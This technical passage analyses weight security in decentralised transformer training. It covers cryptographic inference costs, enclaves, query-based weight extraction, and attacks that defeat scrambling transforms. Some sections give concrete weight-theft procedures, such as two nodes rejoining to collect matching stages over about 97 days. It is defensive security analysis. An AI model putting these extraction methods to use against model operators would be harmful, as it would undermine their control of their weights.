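Running a finished model takes less computation than training it, and more researchers have worked on doing it privately. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems, 49 of which protect both the user's text and the weights. Since 2024, the largest model run with full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion weights. The paper uses published timings to project the time per token for a model with 70 billion weights.

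| Method | Published time per token, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected time per token, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties with keys prepared in advance | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Three parties holding shares | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Two parties combining shares and encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| Encryption only, one request at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

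The fastest method is slower than its time suggests, because that time excludes delivering about 1.4 terabytes of keys before each request. Encryption alone would take 7.6 minutes per token if the system handled 32 requests together, while an ordinary data-centre machine needs tens of milliseconds. Three parties holding shares would be about 10,000 times slower than Petals at its fastest.

Home connections would slow inference further. Das and colleagues project 18 to 58 gigabytes of traffic per token for the three methods that use shares or prepared keys, which would take 24 to 77 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. *Comet* (2025) found that even at 5 gigabits a second, Llama2-7B needed over an hour to produce 16 tokens, and communication took more than 90% of the time. Using more parties also adds computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised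 the response time of small networks from under a second to several seconds, not counting network delay.

Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that participants follow the protocol and only try to learn secrets from what they see. A network of strangers could not rely on this assumption, and protecting against participants who cheat adds considerably more overhead. Long and colleagues reject secret sharing and homomorphic encryption because of their overhead at scale, and these figures support that decision.

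### Trusting a chip

An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose memory the computer's owner cannot read. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it is running, which a network could check before sending a stage's weights. The chip works on ordinary numbers inside the enclave, so it avoids nearly all the overhead described above.

The guarantee depends on the manufacturer and on the chip having no flaws. Das and colleagues exclude systems that use only enclaves from their review because those systems rely on hardware isolation, not cryptography. Researchers have extracted secrets from several commercial enclaves, and a node's owner has unlimited private access to the machine. Slicing the model adds less protection than it might seem to, because a coalition that knows how to open one enclave can probably open the 20 it needs. Many home graphics cards also lack enclaves,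 so requiring them would exclude many volunteers.

### Trusting one machine with a small part

Another option is to keep a small but essential part of the weights on a trusted machine. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) developed this method at Microsoft for companies that want to run their models on other people's devices. It splits each weight matrix into two matrices that add up to the original. The trusted machine keeps one, and the untrusted machine receives the other and does most of the computation.

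Suppose a weight is 7, divided into a secret 5 and a public 2, and the activation is 3.

1. The trusted machine adds a random mask, say 4, to the activation and sends 7.
2. The untrusted machine multiplies this by its part of the weight and returns 14.
3. The trusted machine subtracts 8, which is the mask times the public part and which it computed in advance. It adds 5 × 3 = 15 for the secret part and gets 21, which is 7 × 3.

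The real protocol works modulo a large prime, so the masked activation looks completely random to the untrusted machine. Jain and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited computing power, the untrusted machine learns nothing from these messages beyond the model's input and output. They also add a random check that is almost certain to catch wrong answers.

The proof covers the messages but not the part of the weights that the untrusted machine already holds. Jain and colleagues assume that the split is "safe", meaning that this part barely helps someone who can already query the model. They suggest keeping the largest components of each table secret, but they call this a heuristic and leave the testing to a companion paper. A pipeline relies on a similar assumption, since the untrusted machine holds some weights in readable form and researchers must find out by experiment how much those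 weights help an attacker.

The method also suits a single company better than a crowd of participants, because the trusted machine holds the entire model. It has to know the public part of the weights to compute its corrections. Protocol learning is meant to work without such a party. Each mask is safe to use only once, and computing its correction takes the same multiplication that the trusted machine outsources, so much of the saving comes from doing that work in advance. The machines also have to exchange messages at every layer, which adds about 3 seconds per token for a model with 32 layers and a round trip of 100 milliseconds. The protocol covers only running a finished model, so it would not protect the weights during training.

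Obfuscation, which turns a program into one that people can run but not read, would need no trusted machine. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that obfuscating a simple logical operation on 32 bits takes 23.5 minutes and produces an 11.6-gigabyte program that takes 77 seconds to run. Even if obfuscation became fast and compact, it would not help contributors charge for a model, because anyone with the obfuscated version could run it without paying.

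### Refreshing shares and scrambling stages

Shamir noticed that a dealer can replace all the shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new line through the same starting point. In the earlier example, a new slope of 7 gives the three nodes shares of 1, 8 and 4. A thief who stole node 1's old share, 8, and then node 2's new share, also 8, would draw a flat line and conclude that the secret was 8, when it is 5. Stolen shares reveal the secret only if enough of them come from the same period. Cryptographers later called this proactive secret sharing, and developed ways for the holders to refresh their shares without a dealer.

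Long and colleagues' transforms have a similar purpose. They are random matrices that scramble neighbouring stages, but the model as a whole stays the same, as the secret does in Shamir's scheme.

An old share reveals nothing about the secret without enough others from its period, but an old stage still contains the weights, multiplied by a random matrix. The matrices that Long and colleagues favour act like rotations, which leave many properties of the weights intact. Their ratio of 0.6 for an attacker with a complete set of mismatched stages suggests that the old stages can save up to 40% of the computing power. The pipeline also sends activations in readable form, and an attacker who records them for the same input before and after a change can calculate the bridge matrix that makes the two stages fit. Holders of Shamir shares exchange nothing comparable while they store a secret.

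Both methods depend on people deleting their old pieces, because the secret does not change. If 1,000 of the 1,999 holders kept their shares from the same period, they could reconstruct the secret years later. In a 20-stage pipeline, 20 owners could do the same if each had saved a different stage between the same two changes of the transforms.

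## Experiments on rebuilding a layer from what flows in and out of it

A coalition that has saved 19 of a model's 20 stages may be able to work out the missing one. Its nodes on either side of that stage see the activations that enter and leave it. In the three-stage toy model, dividing the output by the input gave the missing weight. The same idea works for any layer that only multiplies its input by a table of weights, whatever the table's size.

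### Solving for a simple layer

Such a layer computes Y = XW. Each row of X is the input for one token, the matching row of Y is its output, and W is the table of weights. At width 3, W has nine weights. Suppose an attacker records three inputs and their outputs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 3, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 4, 2) |

The first output is row 1 of W plus row 3, the second is row 1 plus row 2, and the last is row 2 plus row 3. Adding the first two outputs and subtracting the last gives (4, 0, 2), which is twice row 1, so row 1 is (2, 0, 1). The attacker then subtracts row 1 from the second output to get row 2, which is (1, 3, 0), and from the first output to get row 3, which is (0, 1, 2).

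This works because no input is a mixture of the others. If the last input had been (2, 1, 1), the sum of the first two, its output would have been (5, 4, 4). The attacker could have predicted that output from the first two, so many different tables would have fit the recordings.

A layer of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and 4,096 independent inputs and their outputs determine them all. Each token supplies one input, so four passages of 1,024 tokens could be enough. At two bytes per number, the recorded inputs and outputs fill 67 megabytes, and a graphics card solves the equations in about a second. Nodes round their activations before sending them, so a careful attacker would record several times as many tokens and compute the best fit.

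Gradients give more equations for the same weights. If the layer in the example receives the gradient (1, 0, 0) for its output, it sends back (2, 1, 0), the first column of W.

W changes with every update during training, so the attacker must see enough tokens between two updates to rebuild it, but this is a weak obstacle. The Pluralis-8B training run processed more than 100,000 tokens a second on average and updated the weights about once a minute. A trainer that relayed one token in a hundred would have seen 4,096 tokens every few seconds.

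### What nonlinear functions hide

Real stages apply nonlinear functions between their tables of weights, and an attacker can undo some of these. Tanh, for example, maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Each output comes from only one input, so the attacker can reverse the function and get linear equations again.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows how many inputs are enough to recover a network's weights. If the attacker sees the activations after every layer, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough for almost every network of this type, with the extra input accounting for the constants that each layer adds. If the attacker sees only the final output, the paper's guarantee requires 2q + 1 inputs, where q is the number of weights. For ten layers of width 4,096, that is about 336 million inputs instead of 4,097.

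The common function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which destroys information. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of inputs can identify every ReLU network, even when the input is a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker tries 0, 0.5 and 1 and always gets 0. A network with a narrow spike at 0.2 would fit these results, and so would one with a narrow spike at 0.7. An attacker can ignore spikes that real text never reaches, and so only needs enough inputs to make a copy accurate on typical ones. Their bounds on the number of inputs needed for this grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and also to the number of layers if the attacker sees only final outputs.

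They also rebuilt some tiny networks. One had two attention layers of width 4, with two heads each. Attention lets each token in a Transformer draw on the others, and heads are copies of it that run in parallel. Training a copy of the network on the activations after each layer gave an essentially exact match from nine inputs, while training on final outputs took about 31. The network lacked the feed-forward blocks, normalisation and residual connections of a real Transformer. A pipeline node also sees less than this attacker did, because it gets activations only at the ends of a stage. Even if the stage is a single Transformer layer, the node can't see the activations between the attention and the feed-forward block, and it misses more if the stage has several layers.

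### Isolating an attention head

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who can choose the inputs to a single attention head can reverse it using very short ones. Short inputs get around the apparent difficulty that every output depends on several tokens. In the case of width 1, each token is one number, and the head has an attention weight w and a value weight v.

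1. The attacker sends the single token 1. With nothing else to attend to, the head returns v, say 2.
2. The attacker sends the tokens 2 and 1. The head gives the first token a share s of its attention and returns 4s + 2(1 − s), or 2 + 2s. An output of 3.46 means that s is 0.73.
3. With two tokens, s equals 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Reversing this gives w = 1.

At width d, the method needs d inputs for the values and about d² for the attention weights, which is 16.8 million at width 4,096. When a head compares tokens in only r dimensions, the number for the attention weights falls to the order of r × d. With r = 128 at the same width, r × d is about half a million.

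Multi-head attention is harder to recover because the attacker sees only the sum of the heads' outputs. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate the heads by sending one altered token followed by m copies of another. Each head contributes a term of the form cr/(m + r), with its own c and r. Varying m reveals the separate terms, and further inputs show which terms belong to the same head. With H heads this takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 inputs. For 32 heads at width 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion inputs of up to 65 tokens. The paper assumes the attacker receives one number per input. A node receives thousands per token, so a real attack might need far fewer inputs.

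These proofs assume exact arithmetic. Kim and Kim show that, under certain conditions, small errors in the outputs lead to small errors in the weights, but the factor relating the two depends on the model and has no general limit. The methods also need made-up inputs. A node that fed made-up activations into a pipeline would risk a ban from verifiers like those in SENTINEL, though a participant in Learning@home could send them freely.

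### What outsiders have copied

Most research on copying weights concerns outsiders who can only query a finished network. Much of it exploits the fact that a ReLU network's output is made of straight lines that bend wherever a neuron switches on. Suppose a network computes 3 × max(0, 2x − 4). An attacker who tries many values of x finds that the output stays at 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 for each unit increase in x. The attacker can therefore write the network as 6 × max(0, x − 2), which is the same function with different weights.

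No outsider could tell the two versions apart, and a thief has no reason to, because a copied stage only needs to give its neighbours the outputs they expect. Experiments that count recovered weights can therefore understate the danger to contributors who want to sell access. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) makes the converse point that matching predictions do not prove an attacker has found the true weights.

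In early work from around 2020, researchers copied two-layer ReLU networks almost exactly by using their gradients, then found that an outsider could estimate gradients by making small changes to the input (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). In 2020 Rolnick and Kording, and separately Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, extended such attacks to deeper ReLU networks. The targets were still small, and the 2024 paper gives three layers and 100 neurons as a typical example.

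More recent papers relax some of the conditions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* covers a variant of ReLU that does not discard negative numbers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require the attacker to know the network's layout, though protocol learning publishes the layout anyway. However, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that the fast attacks typically need networks that compute with 64-bit numbers and are relatively small or simple, so they could not be used on the paper's larger 16-bit models.

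Carlini and colleagues avoided most of these obstacles by attacking only the last layer of a language model, which multiplies the final activations by a table to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it computes each list of 32,000 scores from only 4,096 activations. Once an attacker has collected 4,096 independent lists, every new list is a weighted sum of those. The attacker can therefore find the width by counting the independent lists, and can recover the table from them up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

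Commercial services showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not full lists of scores, but they let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and used the results to reconstruct the full lists.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
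|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the widths, and both it and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. In a model like the smallest LLaMA, this layer holds only about 2% of the weights, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers because of the nonlinear functions there. The result still matters for networks that keep the last stage on a trusted machine, because if users could see token scores, they could copy part of that stage without running a node.

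### What a node inside the run sees

Carlini and colleagues explain why the older attacks fail on commercial language models. Users can send only whole tokens, so they can't make the tiny changes to the input needed to estimate a gradient. The outputs they receive have limited precision, and the models are very large and include attention and other parts that the attacks can't handle. A node inside a training run works with activations and receives real gradients, so it avoids the token problem, but the size and complexity of a stage are still obstacles.

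How much each participant learns about a stage depends on where their nodes are. The table takes stage 5 as an example.

| Observer | What they see of stage 5 |
|---|---|
| Owner of a node in stage 5 | Its weights |
| Owner of a node in stage 4 | Activations going in, and gradients coming back out |
| Owner of a node in stage 6 | Activations coming out, and the gradients sent back to it |
| Both neighbours, for a batch they share | Inputs, outputs and gradients on both sides |
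| A trainer that relays the batch | The same, for every stage |
| A user of the finished model | Only the text that enters and leaves the whole model |

Experiments on split models show that gradients add useful information, though most of these experiments are about recovering private text. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) cut GPT-2 after its sixth layer and attacked the messages that crossed the cut. They recovered 94.2% of the tokens and 13.7% of the documents in full from activations alone. Adding the returned gradients raised this to 97.4% and 37.8%. Their attacker already had the early layers' published weights, so the test does not measure how well an attacker could recover them.

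Research on attacking split models generally focuses on recovering text rather than weights. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks into recovering data, inferring labels, inferring properties of the data and manipulating the model. It lists "functionality stealing" only as a way to reconstruct private inputs. In split learning the data's owner usually runs the early layers, so the obvious target is the text, whereas in protocol learning it is the weights.

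Biswas and colleagues tested something closer to an insider attack on weights, giving the attacker the network's gradients and hidden activations and some access to its weights. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network, the attack recovered between 51 and 57 neurons when the network used Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative number through. With ordinary ReLU it recovered none. Extra access does not guarantee success, even on a small network. But they were trying to recover the true weights, and a functional copy might have been easier.

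### Narrow boundaries

The compression that makes pipelines practical also reduces what a copied stage has to reproduce. In the ResBM method, a node sends 32 numbers per token instead of 4,096. If the next stage were a single linear layer, a copy would need only a table of 32 × 32 numbers, which 32 independent tokens would determine. The true stage might contain millions of weights, but the attacker could ignore any that never affect its output.

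Subspace Networks gives a smaller advantage to someone copying a layer. A stage sends 40 numbers per token, so a copy has only 40 outputs to match. But the receiving node also looks up each token's full embedding, so the inputs can still vary in up to 4,096 directions. A linear copy would have about 164,000 parameters to find instead of 16.8 million, although it would still need 4,096 independent tokens.

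Real stages are nonlinear, and a nonlinear stage can be complex even when its boundary is narrow. The ReLU networks that no finite set of inputs can identify take in only one number and output one number. Attention also combines the numbers of many tokens, so a passage of 1,024 tokens sends 32,768 numbers through a ResBM boundary. Politis and Pappas found that compressed activations can still reveal the text. When they reduced GPT-2's 768 numbers per token to between 64 and 256, an attacker who knew the compressor recovered between 19% and 69% of the tokens, depending on where the model was cut.

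Compressing the inputs and outputs of one stage to 40 numbers reduces the storage needed to record them from about 16 kilobytes per token to 160 bytes. A billion tokens would take 160 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk, instead of 16 terabytes.

### Retraining the missing stage

A coalition that holds the other stages can put an untrained stage in the gap and train only that stage, instead of solving equations. Most language models add each layer's output to its input, so the new stage can start by passing activations through unchanged, which is usually much better than starting from random weights.

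Long and colleagues, who describe this attack, do not measure what fraction of the original compute the retraining takes. Their figure of 0.6 comes from a different attack, in which the thief has every stage but the boundaries do not fit. They mention that the best learning rate was close to the one for fine-tuning a finished model when only a few boundaries were mismatched, and close to the one for training from scratch when many were. A single missing stage leaves only two boundaries to repair, so the retraining may take less compute, though the results they report are for many boundaries.

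Counting the computation gives an upper limit. In a Transformer, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, half of it for the gradients of the activations and half for those of the weights. If a forward pass through one stage takes 1 unit of computation per token, training all 20 stages takes 60 units per token. The next table assumes that stage 10 is missing.

| What the coalition does | Units per token | Share of full training |
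|---|---|---|
| Trains stage 10 to predict the next token, with the other stages frozen | 32 | 53% |
| Computes the inputs with its copies of stages 1 to 9 and trains stage 10 to match recorded outputs | 12 | 20% |
| Trains stage 10 to match recorded inputs and outputs | 3 | 5% |

These shares would equal the excludability ratio, before adding the resources needed to take part, if the new stage needed as many tokens as the original run. It may need far fewer, because matching activations provides 40 or 4,096 target numbers per token, while next-token prediction provides one right answer. Engineers use the same approach, called blockwise distillation, to replace part of a network with a smaller one. Even with no saving in tokens, the share in the bottom row is below the 0.1 that Long and colleagues consider out of reach for a coalition. For Pluralis-8B, that share would be about 1.5 × 10²¹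 operations, which ten L40S cards could do in roughly 20 days at a quarter of their peak speed.

In the case shown in the middle row, random routes give less protection because the coalition no longer needs two nodes that handled the same batch. With Subspace Networks, one node in stage 11 can record both the text and the activations that leave stage 10. The coalition can then compute the inputs to stage 10 by running the text through its copies of the earlier stages. Those copies must come from about the same time as the recording, which is easy once training has ended.

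The same reasoning applies to the stages that an operator keeps on its own machines, as Pluralis did with the first and last. The first stage turns tokens into activations, and the owner of a node in the second stage knows both. The last stage turns activations into a prediction of the next token. The owner of a node in the stage before it knows the activations, and the text contains the next token. One neighbour can therefore collect the training examples for either reserved stage without an accomplice, although the coalition still needs copies of all the stages in between. The size of the reserved stages protects them better. They held 12 of Pluralis-8B's 32 layers, so retraining them on as many tokens as the original run would take about 38% of that run's compute. An operator could raise this share by reserving more layers, but it would have to supply more of the computing power itself.

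An attacker also has to record enough consistent examples. The transforms that Long and colleagues propose would make this harder, because each change of transform alters the activations at every boundary. If the transforms changed every 30 seconds, an attacker's recordings would split into 30-second pieces, each scrambled differently.

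## Simulations of scrambled shards that stop fitting together

Unextractable Protocol Models, a method Long and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, keeps changing a model's weights even after training ends. The network periodically scrambles them at random without changing the model's answers, so a copy of stage 7 from March won't work with a copy of stage 8 from May.

### Folding one matrix into two stages

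Suppose a stage ends by multiplying its activations by a table of weights V, and the next stage begins by multiplying them by a table U. An activation x leaves the earlier stage as xV and becomes xVU in the next. A change of scrambling has three steps:

1. The earlier stage draws a random square matrix T, the transform, and computes its inverse T⁻¹, the matrix that undoes it. It sends both to the next stage.
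2. The earlier stage replaces V with VT, and the next stage replaces U with T⁻¹U.
3. Both stages delete T and T⁻¹.

T and T⁻¹ cancel, so the output is still xVU, but xVT now crosses the internet instead of xV. Each later change multiplies the weights, which already contain the old transforms, by a new one.

The table shows one activation, x = (1, 1), through two changes. The transform at time 1 has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the transform at time 2 has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

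| Time | Rows of V | Rows of U | Activation sent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (5, 4) |
| 1 | (−2, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, −1), (2, 1) | (−3, 1) | (5, 4) |
| 2 | (1, −2), (0, −1) | (2, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −3) | (5, 4) |

An attacker who joins V from time 0 to U from time 2 gets (−1, −2) instead of (5, 4). The attacker needs the product of the two transforms to repair the join. This product, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix, has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Here it only flips the sign of the second number, but in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models they tested, it would contain 4.2 million numbers with no visible pattern.

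A node receives the transform for each change it takes part in, so it can convert its weights back by one step. An attacker could exploit this by leaving stage 7 and rejoining in stage 8 half a minute later, so newcomers have to wait for two changes. Long and colleagues argue that for any longer gap, the attacker would have to guess the transform connecting the two sets of weights.

### Skip connections and normalisation

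A Transformer layer adds its output to its input along a path called a skip connection. Scrambling breaks this addition, because the input arrives under one transform and the output leaves under another. Long and colleagues put an extra matrix Q on the skip path. Q starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and each change replaces it with T⁻¹QT′, where T is the transform at the front of the layer and T′ the transform at the back. (They also put a transform in the middle of the layer, between the attention and the feed-forward block.)

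Q therefore depends on both ends of the stage, so a stolen stage has to match both of its neighbours at once. Long and colleagues call this full incompatibility. In a network without skip connections, the weights at each end of a stage depend only on the boundary at that end, so an attacker could match the stages in pairs, each pair from a different week. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility and consider it too weak in practice.

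Normalisation also had to change. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's activations by their overall size and then multiplies each number by a learned scale. Long and colleagues fold the scales into the next table of weights. Before measuring the activations' size, they also multiply them by another matrix, which undoes all the transforms so far and applies a fixed random rotation that does not affect the size.

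### Why rotations, and why Muon

Most of the tests used orthogonal transforms, which rotate or mirror a list of numbers without changing its length, as both matrices in the example do. Their inverses are easy to compute, and rounding errors build up slowly. Long and colleagues calculated that the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of changes for orthogonal transforms, but exponentially for transforms that stretch some directions more than others. They also tried transforms that stretch or shrink each direction slightly, by a factor between e^−ε and e^ε, hoping a thief would find these harder to undo.

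During training, a node that scrambles its weights must also transform the optimizer's statistics about past gradients to match. When an orthogonal transform is applied to a weight matrix, its gradients transform the same way. Muon keeps only a running average of gradients, so the node can apply the same transform to that average. Muon's updates also transform in the same way as the gradients, so training continues exactly as it would without scrambling.

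Adam and AdamW, the usual optimizers for language models, also keep a running average of each gradient's square, and squaring discards the sign. Gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squares (1, 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives about (0, 1.4) and (1.4, 0), with squares (0, 2) and (2, 0). A node that has stored only (1, 1) can't tell which of these new squares is right, so Long and colleagues use Muon instead. Aboudib and colleagues found that Muon spreads a model's information over more directions, which makes compression harder.

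### What the simulations measured

Long and colleagues first checked that scrambling leaves a finished model intact. They applied 10,000 changes to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, which most services use, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable. They solved this by keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk, scrambling that copy and reloading the rounded weights each time.

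They measured the cost of serving on Llama 3.2 1B, with a new transform every 30 seconds:

- Changing a transform took about 0.05 seconds on an A100 processor, nearly all of it spent drawing the random matrix. They put the added delay at about 3%, which fits if the model's 16 layers change one after another.
- The transforms added about 0.1% to the traffic. This is a share of uncompressed activations, and in a pipeline that compressed its activations a hundredfold it would be closer to 10%.
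- The extra matrices took about 10% more graphics memory, or roughly a gigabyte.

The simulations used Muon to train GPT-2 models of three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens of web text, with a change every half a million tokens, or about 3,800 in all. The table gives the final loss (lower is better).

| | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrambling | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Orthogonal transforms | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
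| Slight stretching (ε = 0.01) | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| More stretching (ε = 0.1) | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| Strong stretching (ε = 0.5) | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

Orthogonal transforms don't reduce the model's quality, and changing them every 100 training steps added only 1.6% to the training time. Transforms that noticeably stretch vectors ruin training, so training a good model requires rotations or something very close to them.

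Long and colleagues then attacked their own method. They scrambled Llama 3.2 1B so that no two neighbouring layers matched, simulating a thief who had collected every layer at a different time, and fine-tuned the result on web text. The scrambled model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained model. Getting it down to 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model from scratch to that level. Reaching 17 took about 80%. The results held for Meta's published weights and for a model they had trained themselves, and stretching increased the compute needed only slightly. The excludability ratio of 0.6 comes from these tests.

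Each simulation ran on a single machine. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a real network or attacks that exploit timing, and that delay and traffic would depend on the connections.

### The odds against collecting matching stages

The earlier calculation of a coalition's odds counted any copy of a stage, however old. With scrambling, the copies must come from nearly the same time. Let p again be the coalition's share of the nodes, R the number of replicas and S the number of stages, but let T now be the number of changes of transform.

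1. The coalition has a node in a given stage at a given time with probability of about pR.
2. Each node can convert its weights by one step, so copies from three consecutive times can all move to the middle one. The coalition gets a given stage within those three times with probability of about 3pR.
3. It gets all S stages within the same three times with probability of about (3pR)^S.
4. A period of T changes contains T − 2 runs of three, so the total is about (T − 2)(3pR)^S.

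In the earlier example, the coalition controls one node in a thousand, and there are 10 replicas and 20 stages. This makes 3pR equal to 0.03, and 0.03^20 is about 3.5 × 10⁻³¹. After a million changes, about a year at one every 30 seconds, the coalition's chance of success is still only 3.5 × 10⁻²⁵. Without scrambling, it is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 rounds.

These odds depend on 3pR staying small, and Long and colleagues suggest keeping it below 0.2. That limits the coalition to 0.7% of the nodes with 10 replicas, and to 0.07% with 100. If the coalition has 1% of the nodes and there are 30 replicas, 3pR is 0.9, and the exact version of the formula gives the coalition even odds after about 22,000 changes, or eight days. The odds also depend on the number of stages, and with only 10 stages and 3pR at 0.2, the coalition's chance over a year is about 4%. Scrambling doesn't protect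 against a coalition that holds every stage at once.

### Seeing one stage twice

The formula counts only the bridges between neighbouring times, because nodes are supposed to delete each transform after use. But the nodes belong to strangers, who can save the transforms. The owner of a node that stays in stage 8 from March to May can multiply the saved transforms to get the bridges for the boundaries on both sides of the stage.

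Enforcing the deletion would not help, because the owner also has the weights from before and after. In the example, V at time 2 equals V at time 0 multiplied by the bridge, so anyone with both copies of V can solve for the bridge. This is easier in a Transformer under Long and colleagues' equations, because the extra normalisation matrix is the inverse of all the incoming transforms, multiplied by a fixed rotation. Multiplying March's copy of this matrix by the inverse of May's cancels the rotation and leaves exactly the incoming bridge. The skip matrices then give the outgoing bridge. An operator using only rotations could drop the normalisation matrix, since rotations don't change the size of an activation, but the ordinary weights of a finished model would still reveal the same bridges.

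The owner does not need to stay, since two visits to the same stage are enough. The stage's identity is meant to be secret, but the owner can recognize it because a rotation leaves some properties of the weights unchanged. In the example, the rows of V have squared lengths of 5 and 1 at all three times. For larger tables, the singular values, which measure how strongly a table stretches its inputs in each of its main directions, also stay the same. Long and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the rotation scrambles one of the two sets of directions well enough to reveal nothing useful about the weights. Even if that is true for a single copy, the owner can still compare singular values to tell whether two copies are of the same stage.

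Two nodes could use this to copy a whole finished model:

1. Node A holds stage 1 while node B holds stage 2, so their copies fit together.
2. B stays where it is. A leaves and rejoins under new names until the network puts it in stage 3, which then fits B's current copy of stage 2.
3. A stays while B rejoins until it gets stage 4, and so on up to stage 20.

Each stage overlaps in time with the next, and the owner saw each one for long enough to cover the time between its two overlaps. The owner can also identify neighbouring nodes, even if the network hides the stage numbers, because neighbours receive the same transform. With random assignment, each stage takes 20 placements on average, so the whole model takes 400. This would take about 97 days at Pluralis-8B's median wait of 5.8 hours. Two graphics cards for that long would cost about $5,800 at Cruz's price of $1.25 an hour per card,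 and ten or twenty nodes would finish much sooner.

Full incompatibility was meant to prevent a coalition from matching stages in pairs from different weeks. If a coalition can bridge any stage it has seen twice, its odds are those of partial incompatibility, which Long and colleagues approximate as ((T − 2)(3pR)²)^(S − 1). The next table uses the exact versions of both formulas for the coalition with one node in a thousand.

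| Changes of transform | Time at one change per 30 seconds | All stages needed within three times | Neighbouring pairs enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.003% |
| 3,800 | 32 hours | 10⁻²⁷ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | Practically certain |

Both formulas assume that the network reshuffles every node at each change, so a real coalition would need longer than the times shown.

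Long and colleagues call neighbouring pairs a key issue. They argue that under their placement rules an attacker would have to move all its nodes at once and hope that two of them land side by side. But the attacker doesn't have to move both nodes. Keeping each node in its first stage also gives a patient attacker the longest bridges, so the rule that makes stages slower to collect also makes them easier to join.

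This attack is weaker during training because the weights themselves change between visits, and the bridges undo only the scrambling. An operator could also weaken the attack while serving the model by continuing to train it. Enclaves that kept a stage's weights from the node's owner would stop the attack, but a network with working enclaves would have little need for transforms.

### Whether the inputs must be identical

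An attacker can also find a bridge by recording activations at a boundary for the same text at two times, then solving for the bridge as for a missing linear layer. If the bridge is a rotation, the best fit has a direct formula, known as orthogonal Procrustes, which *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (Grave, Joulin and Berthet, 2018) describes. In the example, an attacker who saw (1, 3) at time 0 and (1, −3) at time 2 for the same input would need only one more such pair to find the bridge.

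Long and colleagues concede that this attack would bring the excludability ratio close to zero, but they reply that a network rarely receives the same input twice. An attacker who controls an earlier stage could send the same made-up activations both times, but the network can compare each node's activations with those of its replicas and expel a node that doesn't match.

However, the attacker can run the second pass on its own computers, so the network needs to process the text only once. Suppose a coalition saved stage 1 in March, and in May one of its nodes in stage 2 recorded the incoming activations. If the coalition knows May's text, it can run it through the March copy of stage 1. The results differ from the May recordings only by the bridge, so the coalition can use the two sets of activations to join stages 1 and 2. It can then compute the activations that leave stage 2, repeat the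 calculation for stage 3, and so on. Its nodes send no false activations, so there is nothing to detect. In a pipeline that uses Subspace Networks, every node already receives the text. The coalition would need all the stages and a few thousand tokens at each boundary. Long and colleagues did not test this version of the attack.

A coalition could find identical activations even without knowing the text. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests open with the same words, the activations for those words differ only in the transforms applied to them. Chat services commonly start every request with the same instructions. Llama 3.2 1B has a width of 2,048, so about that many tokens of shared opening text would determine a bridge. Rotations preserve the lengths of activations and the angles between them, so the coalition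 can also recognise the shared tokens.

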